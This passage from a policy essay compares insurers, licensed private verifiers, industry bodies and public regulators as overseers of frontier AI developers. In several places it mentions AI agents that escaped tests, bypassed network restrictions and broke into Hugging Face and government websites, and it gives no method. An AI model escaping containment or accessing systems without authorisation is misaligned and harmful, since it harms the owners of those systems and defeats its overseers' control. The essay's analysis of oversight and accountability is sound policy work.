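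Shipping clubs, however, have many members and can expel a careless one without much loss. A mutual of five developers that expelled one would lose roughly a fifth of its income, so it might be lenient instead. Members would object if one of them took far more risk than the rest, because they would share the losses, but they would be less eager to adopt a precaution that slowed them all down. A mutual is therefore better suited to restraining the most reckless developer than to making the whole industry more cautious. It is more independent than a pure captive, but the companies it judges still own it.

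### What cyber insurance failed to do

The most direct evidence against regulating AI through insurers comes from computer security, where people had similar hopes for insurance. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the government and the industry expected insurers to learn from claims which protections worked and to give discounts to companies that used them, just as a sprinkler system lowers the cost of fire insurance. They also expected insurers to keep up with attackers better than any regulator could, because insurers renewed policies every year.

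The cyber insurance market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, it did little to make computers safer. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers were short of data. Insurers used long questionnaires to judge a client's security, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by a client's revenue and industry. Companies therefore had little financial reason to spend more on security, since their premiums would stay about the same.

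Competition made this worse. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many insurers kept using questionnaires because they feared that closer inspection would upset clients and send them elsewhere. Then, in 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a surge of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

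Some insurers also found that providing lawyers was a cheaper way to reduce claims than improving security. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which protections had failed, because victims could use the record in court. This reduced the client's liability, but neither the client nor the insurer learned how to prevent the next attack. An AI developer's insurer would have the same incentive to discourage a written record after an agent escaped.

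Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts agree even less about how to make a model safe than about how to protect a network. They make an exception for harms like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses and agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, goes further and credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout also points to the industry's profits. In 2017, the year of two enormous cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims. He blames the later surge in losses largely on the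 pandemic, when staff suddenly began working from home.

The improvements are relevant, but the profits are weak evidence that clients became safer. The profits show only that insurers collected enough money to cover their claims, partly by excluding catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff had already accepted that crude prices might keep insurers solvent.

Trout argues that even a crude premium, based only on the size of a developer's operations, gives the developer a reason to scale back when the insurer can't tell whether it is careful. That could slow a race between developers. But a developer would pay the same premium with or without good containment, so the premium would give it no reason to improve containment.

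He also thinks insurers can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe when they knowingly cover it. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate is impressive, but a reactor keeps much the same design for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months.

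The cyber record is more damaging to Weil's plan than to the mutual. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses the client. When disasters are rare, an insurer that charges too much still loses clients at once, but one that charges too little may not face claims for years, so a lenient insurer can prosper for a long time. Cyber insurers behaved much as this would predict. A single mutual with a few large members would not risk losing them to a less inquisitive rival, provided the law required them to buy insurance and barred captives. Weil's proposed duty to publish risk assessments would help, since outsiders could compare a lenient insurer's reasoning with that of its competitors.

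Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require audits, tests and reports of AI incidents now, although they admit that regulators will struggle with many of the same questions as insurers. Trout also wants disclosure rules, because they limit what lawyers can hide and give insurers more information. He worries that a government that leaves the work to insurers may never develop its own expertise. The United States did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber attacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting at which officials had hoped insurers would gather the data for them.

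## The view that licensed private verifiers or an industry body should do the checking

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits and tests of AI models. Supporters of private verification doubt that a government could hire enough good inspectors to carry these out, or that its rules would keep up with the models. They want the government to license private organisations to check the developers, and to supervise those organisations.

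### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest account of the idea, which the pair first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate.

Hadfield and Clark point out that developers are supposed to make AI fair, safe or explainable under existing laws and official guidelines, which rarely define how to measure any of this. Governments mostly leave the details to bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. The public must buy the standards to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of ISO's AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share copies.

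Private engineers wrote good safety standards for steamboat boilers in 1836, and hardly anyone objected, because everybody agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how much bias or danger to accept from AI in return for its benefits. Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should set those limits and leave private experts to work out how to meet them.

In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it. Every carmaker must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulator can write rules, inspect the cars' data and collect fines. The government tracks accidents and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence if the cars under that regulator crash too often. In theory, the regulators compete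 on cost and convenience but not on leniency, because a lenient regulator would fail to achieve the required outcome.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI is biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to see whether it can be made to do something dangerous. A group of experts would license these companies, at first on the general principle that their tests must justify high confidence that terrorists could not use the model to help make certain toxins. The group would add more precise requirements as it learned.

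This example is harder than the one about cars because a government can count crashes but not the attacks that good testing prevented. It also can't wait for an attack to find out which red-teaming company was careless. The expert group would have to judge the companies' methods instead, which takes much of the technical knowledge whose scarcity was the reason for using private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more experts and more money for supervision. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded oversight by the American aviation regulator.

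The small number of frontier developers causes another problem. Hadfield and Clark hope that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but with only a handful of developers, it might have as many regulators to supervise as companies. They also concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. They suggest that regulators could get more clients by seeking licences from many countries at once. That would help with facial recognition, which many companies sell, but it would add few clients at the frontier, where the same developers sell everywhere.

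### Ball's voluntary certificate

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes much of its plan from Hadfield and Clark but lets developers decide whether to join. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which developed the idea of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and campaigns for it.

He distrusts a single public regulator partly because lawyers, doctors and other groups that may lose business to AI would have one place to lobby for slower development or less useful products. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has lacked money and modern computers, even though both parties support its work.

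Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, and each would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer that wanted a certificate would choose one of these bodies to audit it every year. The certificate would cover the whole company, including models it used only internally, because individual models change too often.

In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares AI with the telephone network, where fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. He thinks a developer that had to pay for everything people did with its models would be paying for the misuse of intelligence in general. He also has practical objections to lawsuits, including that victims receive only about half of the money awarded, by one estimate.

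The safe harbour would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or cover harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. OpenAI's agents did something close to this a year later when they broke into Hugging Face, and a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim over the break-in.

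The clinic whose records a criminal wiped with a model's help would do worse. If the developer had a certificate and had been merely careless, the clinic could sue only the criminal, whom it might never find. Ball answers that the audits would prevent more of these attacks than the threat of lawsuits does. If he is wrong, victims would lose their compensation without becoming any safer. He also mentions weaker versions, including one that protects developers only from claims below a threshold such as $500 million. Another would have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, so the clinic could still try to show that the audit had missed something.

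Ball's plan also depends on liability being a real threat. A developer that expects to win its lawsuits has little reason to pay for audits that would protect it from being sued. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit developers' liability for misuse, which would give them without audits the protection that Ball would make them earn through audits.

He expects some developers to look for the most lenient private body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent body, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a body known to be lax. But if one body had certified half of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The commission might well hesitate to do that, and developers could guess that it would.

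### Which payments make a verifier careful

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to work out how a government should reward private regulators. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can spend 1 unit of money on good testing tools, or save the money and catch no unsafe companies. Each company sees what its regulator chooses before deciding whether to develop AI safely. An unsafe company saves money and usually reaches the market first, but risks a disaster in which it would lose its winnings. A regulator with good tools catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and slows it down. Over many rounds, regulators and companies tend to copy the peers that are doing best.

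Bova and his colleagues focused mainly on cases where companies left alone would cut corners, even though society as a whole would be better off if they didn't. In these cases, many companies learn to behave safely only when they have a careful regulator. The table shows what a regulator then earns per company, after paying for its tools, if the government offers 1.2 units.

| How the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
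|---|---|---|
| A flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| A payment that it takes back if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Regulators receive the flat payment even if they do nothing. The bounty fails because a careful regulator deters its companies from misbehaving and then has nobody to catch. Without bounties, it loses the money it spent on tools, so it stops buying them, and the companies go back to cutting corners. In the model, bounties had almost no effect on anyone's behaviour in the long run.

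Bova and his colleagues call the third rule a "vigilant incentive". It pays the regulator for deterring unsafe work, even in years when there is nothing to find. Under this rule, many regulators chose to be careful and many more companies developed AI safely.

The payment did not make every regulator careful. Once companies are behaving safely whoever regulates them, a careless regulator keeps its full 1.2 units, so regulators become less careful and some companies start cutting corners again. When companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, even a careful regulator misses so many that it expects to keep only 36 percent of the payment, which does not cover its costs. A higher payment would help in that case, but where the danger is small it would also produce strict regulators who slow down harmless work. For the same reason, better detection does not always improve the outcome in this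 model, and a detection rate of about 60 percent gave the best balance. Bova and his colleagues also found that regulatory markets struck this balance better than direct government regulation.

The study gives a good reason to reject bounties, because its argument against them does not depend on the exact numbers. The study is weaker evidence that regulatory markets would work for frontier AI. The government can take back a payment only if it discovers the unsafe company that the regulator missed, so it needs its own inspectors or incident reports. The model also matches each company with a regulator, so it does not test what happens when companies shop around for a lenient one. Its 50 companies learn by imitation, whereas a few large developers may plan ahead and anticipate what their regulators will do.

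### The bills and laws

American legislators have begun to turn these ideas into law. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an early attempt and the closest to Ball's plan. It would have let the state's attorney general choose private bodies to certify AI models, and the developer of a certified model could have used the certificate to defend itself in court.

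Connecticut has gone further than any other state, though only with a trial. The trial is part of SB 5, a 39-section AI law that also covers companion chatbots and automated hiring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers to check whether companies comply with state law on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A research institute will then evaluate the results. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, gives the starting date as 1 July 2027. Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 that orders a legislative commission to study whether verifiers would be feasible but does not create any, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

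The most ambitious proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its sponsors include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

| Scheme | Who licenses the verifiers | Who pays them | What their approval does in court | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The attorney general | Developers that choose to apply | As introduced, it gave developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage | Introduced in 2025, and not law when Connecticut acted in 2026 |
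| Connecticut, SB 5 | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five | The state runs the trial, which Fathom describes as voluntary | The trial concerns compliance with state law | Signed in 2026, with the trial due in 2027 |
| Virginia, SB 384 and HB 797 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Study ordered in April 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | The largest developers, which must hire one | It gives developers no protection, but verifiers are immune from most lawsuits | LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to committee in July 2026 |

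The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of private check. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenues above $50 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and an outside auditor would check every year whether they had followed it. Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the plan was good enough. This second check matters more, because a developer can follow a weak plan.

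The IVO would also check models that a developer used only internally, so it could examine the kind of activity that led to the 2026 break-ins. It would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have fourteen days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. If new information showed that an earlier favourable report was wrong, the IVO would have a week to correct it. The IVO would have no power to stop work itself, but if it found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

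Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He likes that it does not write technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date. An earlier draft had a similar structure, in which the director of a federal AI standards centre would have licensed the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

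The bill's flexibility has a drawback, however. It defines an acceptable level of safety as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. If a model could speed up cancer research but also slightly raised the chance of an epidemic, an IVO would have to decide whether the benefit was worth the risk. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this sort of choice. The Commerce Department could narrow the question with its own rules, and would need to if the scheme were to answer their objection to standards bodies.

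The bill would also stop states from imposing their own verification duties on developers. Connecticut's trial might survive because it is voluntary, but a state could not make verification compulsory even if the trial succeeded. States would lose much of the chance to learn from one another, which Elinor Ostrom valued.

### An industry body

Some people would prefer one body for the whole industry to several competing verifiers. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organization, a body that an industry runs or funds and that makes and enforces rules for its members under public supervision. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join, and FINRA examines them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of FINRA's rules. Demis Hassabis,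 who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the US Treasury backed a plan for one in July 2026.

The main advantage of a single industry body over a market of verifiers is that a developer could not switch to a more lenient one. The body could also compare what it learned at different companies. If it saw agents bypassing network restrictions at one developer, it could warn the others the same week, whereas competing verifiers might keep the discovery to themselves.

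But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can do without any one of them. A body that relied on a handful of AI developers for its income could not afford to expel one, and neither could their mutual insurer. The body's independence would depend on details such as who appointed the board, whether developers had to join and whether a public agency could overrule it. If the developers chose most of the board and could leave when they liked, the body would have only as much power over them as they allowed. Backing from a strong public agency would help, but the agency would then need its own experts. American constitutional law also limits how much power a private body can hold without public supervision.

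A stock exchange has a related power because it sets conditions for the companies it lists. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed using listing standards to oversee AI developers. A developer could avoid the standards by listing elsewhere or staying private, so they would mostly bind companies that wanted to show investors they were careful.

The developers' most immediate commitments are voluntary. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed an accord on AI safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled. This is still quicker than legislation.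 The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year to hire an IVO after the government licensed the first one able to take clients. But a company that dismissed a critical auditor would break its commitment under the accord without breaking the law.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

The most damaging objection to private verification is that developers choose and pay the people who check them. Weil raised it when he proposed giving the job to insurers. The problem is worse when there are few developers. A verifier with two clients may lose half its income if it fails one client's model, while a rival that passes the same model may gain a client.

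Supporters reply that verifiers would also answer to the government. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this accountability by requiring the government to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had approved turned out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is close to the rule that worked best in Bova and colleagues' model, because it takes income away from careless verifiers but not from honest ones.

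The threat works only if failures are discovered. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could prosper for years, as a lenient insurer can. The bill also weakens the threat by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, not for purely financial losses, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with especially strong evidence. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could ruin a small organisation. But credit-rating agencies had legal protection for their mistakes before the 2008 financial crisis, and Hadfield and Clark treat those agencies as a warning.

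Other remedies would reduce the verifier's dependence on its client. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make an annual auditor's fee depend on the result, and forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other. For IVOs, it leaves the rules on conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but the auditor still hopes to be hired again next year. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards of private bodies, and limiting their share of the staff. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts, so they are easier to justify for the people who sign the reports than for every engineer who helps with the tests.

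Hadfield and Clark also expect verifiers to expose competitors that cheat, since each would like to win the others' clients. That seems optimistic when a verifier cannot see a competitor's evidence. The FRONTIER Act offers a more practical check, because the government could order a new assessment at any time to test whether an earlier one was right. If a different IVO did the new assessment, each IVO would know that another might repeat its tests and find what it had missed.

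None of these measures stops the developer from choosing its own verifier. The government could instead assign verifiers itself and pay them from a charge on all developers. The developer could then no longer reward a lenient verifier or dismiss a strict one. The FRONTIER Act already includes a fee on developers to cover the cost of registering them, so a larger fee would not be a big change. Assigning verifiers would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better and cheaper tests. But verifiers could compete for assignments, and the government could favour those that found serious flaws others had missed, as long as it also paid them properly when there was nothing to find.

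## The case for one public authority

If the government assigned verifiers and paid them, a public body would already run much of the system. Supporters of a single public authority would also have that body make the most important decisions itself, above all whether a developer may train or release a dangerous model.

The best argument for a single public authority is about timing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no court can retrieve every copy, and an agent that escapes a test may do damage within hours. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whether the developer may go ahead, and needs the power to enforce that decision. Courts mostly act after the harm. An insurer can refuse cover, but a developer with no legal duty to insure can carry on without it. A verifier can report a danger but must wait for someone else to act on it.

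Adding more overseers doesn't settle who makes the final decision. Suppose five bodies each judge whether a model is safe to release. If all five must agree, the most cautious one decides, and if one approval is enough, the most lenient one does. They could vote, but then someone must have the authority to set the voting rule and enforce the result.

The 2026 break-ins strengthened this argument. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States were still unreleased. Rules about what a company may sell would have applied too late. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

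British regulators can neither test an AI model before its release nor block it, and developers cooperate with the country's AI Security Institute voluntarily. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that a committee of MPs and peers wants a single independent body, created by statute, that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions.

The United States also relies heavily on promises. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and AI executives signed the White House accord that month, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models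 without independent safety guardrails. If it wins, a single state will have made a decision that affects the whole country, which is an unusual way to make national policy.

### What international bodies suggest

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the fullest comparison of central and scattered oversight. It uses the history of trade and environmental treaties to ask whether AI needs one international organisation, and treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Because it is about relations between countries, only some of its findings apply inside a single country.

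One argument for a central body is that it would have more power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental treaties have no equivalent central body, and they have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction. National regulators can also clash. For example, a privacy regulator might order a developer to delete records that a safety regulator needs for an investigation. But a national legislature can settle such a conflict, and no one has that power over the world's treaties.

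The efficiency argument for centralizing international oversight also applies, with little change, within one country. Hundreds of international environmental agreements have their own meetings and staff, and poorer countries struggle to take part in them all. Cihon and colleagues noticed that AI bodies were also competing for the same few machine-learning experts. If a country divides ten specialists among five overseers, each may well understand a frontier model less than a single overseer with all ten would.

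Slowness is one argument against a central body. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol for three years, and it took another eight to come into force. A national law doesn't need other countries' consent, but Congress has been slow too. The law scholar Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, warns that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

Cihon and colleagues also feared that a central body would be brittle. Lobbyists would need to win over only one institution, and a useless institution could still block a better one. A scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail together. This worry applies fully to a national regulator that deals with a handful of very rich companies. However, those companies can afford to send lobbyists to every overseer, while a small campaign group may be able to lobby only one. Cihon and colleagues thought good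 design could reduce the brittleness, for example through laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

Forum shopping means choosing whichever institution is likeliest to give the answer one wants. Rich countries did this when they moved talks about intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally to the WTO. It can also be useful, as when campaigners against landmines got a ban by going outside the usual negotiations. A single national regulator would stop a developer from looking for a lenient verifier at home, though not from moving its training abroad.

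Strict treaties deter powerful states, which can refuse to sign, but a national law binds a company whether it agrees or not. This largely removes one of the main obstacles to a strong central body, so the case for one authority is stronger within a country than internationally. Cihon and colleagues did not take a side on the international question. They thought a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and suggested monitoring whether existing bodies contradicted each other, cooperated and filled gaps. In Britain, at least, nobody has filled the gap in testing before release.

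### Who has the power in a polycentric system

Morrison, Adger and colleagues raise a different objection in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019). They complain that studies of polycentric systems map the authorities but tend to ignore how unequal their power is. Two systems can look alike in these studies even if a few participants in one of them get their way on almost everything.

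Morrison and colleagues distinguish the power that laws give to official bodies from two less visible kinds. "Pragmatic power" belongs to the people who apply the rules and can apply them loosely. "Framing power" is the ability to shape how others see the problem. Both have affected Australia's Great Barrier Reef, a World Heritage site protected by national and state laws. Officials sympathetic to industry avoided using some rules. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media blamed the reef's protectors for holding up economic development, which created public support for repealing related laws. Morrison and colleagues add that having many authorities can both enable and hide such manoeuvres.

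AI developers employ most of the experts, run many of the tests and supply much of the language used to discuss the risks. Several overseers could therefore be legally independent and still depend on the same company to tell them which risks to worry about.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that more centralised arrangements may suit new problems with little agreement on the solution and very unequal power, while highly decentralised ones may suit familiar problems where people agree on the solution and power is fairly even. Frontier AI fits the first description well. But they offered this as an idea for future research, and even their centralised version is a form of polycentric governance. In all three cases they examined, a strong authority had set rules or policy from above, and people lower down had weakened or exploited them. A single AI regulator would also depend on inspectors who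 might go easy on a developer. The research gives more support to having a strong central authority than to having only one authority.

### The lesson from financial crises

The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, argues against leaving AI to an industry body. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be part of AI regulation, but "never the entire thing". He worries that a hurried system would entrench a few companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, warns that companies can use "safety" to shield themselves from competition. She wants democratic oversight in which workers and civil society take part.

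Advocates of a single public authority fear a failure like the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks and other financial institutions assured regulators that they were managing their credit default swaps well, according to Cornell Policy Review's *The Perils of Self-Regulation*. These swaps work like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, concludes that good risk management in each firm can still miss a danger to the whole system. A bank might judge its own swaps sound without knowing how many rivals had made the same bet. Similarly, every AI developer might trust a monitoring method that fails for all of them at once.

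Congress had already expanded the powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1975, after gaps appeared in American stockbrokers' self-regulation, as the Cato Institute recounts. But public supervisors also missed the danger at the banks in 2008. Financial history is therefore good evidence that an industry body needs a public authority above it, but much weaker evidence that the authority will foresee the next crisis.

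### The European Union's powers

The European Union comes closest to a working example of a single public authority. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful of these models must assess and reduce the risks the models pose.

The European Commission can begin by demanding information from a developer. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers, and the developer has to reply, according to the Commission's *Article 91* page. Officials may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

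The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined.

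Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. Some companies might accept that fine to stay ahead, so the threat of losing the European market probably matters more.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the first test cases. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models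 cannot break out of. A private verifier could have asked the same questions, but the company would have had to answer only if a contract or another law required it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The European Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. OpenAI had disclosed its break-in in July, so even a regulator with strong powers can take months to open a formal case.

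The AI Act's exemption for research may also hinder the investigations. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Research is exempt for a good reason, which is that a university laboratory shouldn't need to satisfy EU regulators before each experiment, but that reason is much weaker once an experiment has resulted in unauthorized access to someone else's computers.

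If the lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a finished model but has little power over the stage that worries MacCarthy and Beier most. Sharma's plan to license engineers may have the same weakness. Even if the Commission wins the argument, it could intervene, but European developers wouldn't need its approval before they start training. The strongest case for one authority is a case for requiring that approval.

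### Anthropic's draft bill

When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls and made the company disable it, Lawfare reports. The department did this without a law designed for the purpose. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The episode shows that one authority can act quickly, but also arbitrarily when no statute sets out what a developer must do to satisfy it.

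Anthropic's own proposal would restrict the government much more. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

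The two systems differ in who has to go to court. In Europe the Commission can act first, and the developer can then ask a court to overturn the decision. Under Anthropic's draft the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block anything, and it would probably lose if the tests were inconclusive. The word "imminent" makes the government's case harder still, because a model can be dangerous long before anyone can point to an approaching disaster. For example, it might help someone make a biological weapon, but only after a year's work.

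Even so, the Fable 5 episode shows why a developer would want a judge to check an official's decisions. A compromise would let a regulator suspend a release for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion but require the regulator to justify any longer ban in court.

### Replies from the polycentric side

Ostrom's followers can accept a strong public regulator as one centre among several. Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* describes European AI governance this way, with polycentric systems embedded in the EU's legal framework. Decker's main example is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states are represented. Morrison and colleagues observe that central and polycentric systems almost always coexist. The Commission can have a model recalled, but it can't set insurers' premiums or decide what damages courts award.

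This reply is a large concession, because the regulator would make the final decision on whether a model may be released, unless a court overruled it. The Ostroms' theory allows for that, since they always accepted that some problems need one decision covering everyone affected.

Critics of a single regulator also reply that it can be captured, or simply wrong. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Self-Governance, Polycentricity, and Environmental Policy* uses the Ostroms' point about local knowledge to warn against concentrating decisions in federal bureaucracies. The law professor Kevin Frazier doubts that the American government has the necessary skills. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that the government's existing systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging developers'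 safeguards. A regulator without those skills could ban a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, and its mistake would apply to the whole country.

More money and better staff would help, but no regulator will always be right. It can lift a mistaken ban later, though the delay will have meant lost benefits, but nobody can take back weights that a developer has published with its approval. This is a reason to let one authority block a release for everyone, but not to let its approval protect a developer from courts, insurers and other overseers, who may notice what it missed.

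People who agree on a public body with the power to stop a model can still disagree about much else. Developers will want its approval to give them some protection in court, since otherwise they bear the cost of regulation and still risk lawsuits. Victims and state governments have the opposite interest. People also disagree about whether the regulator or the developer should have to prove its case when test results are unclear, and whether a company should need permission before it begins a training run, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

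## What each authority can find out about a developer

Regulators, judges, insurers and licensing boards cannot act against a dangerous model until they know it is dangerous, and they depend on the developer for most of their information. They differ a lot in how much they can learn and how freely they can share it.

### Professions, courts, insurers and verifiers

A professional body relies on what its members choose to report. A doctor can tell her medical board that a diagnostic tool misses tumours, but she knows little about how the developer trained it. An engineer at the developer may know a great deal, and under Sharma's licensing plan her complaint to an AI board could start an investigation. Without such a board, she can go to her managers, a government office or a journalist, perhaps in breach of a confidentiality agreement. American medical boards generally keep complaints private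 and publish only the discipline that follows. If an AI board did the same, insurers and courts would learn of a flaw only when the board disciplined someone for it.

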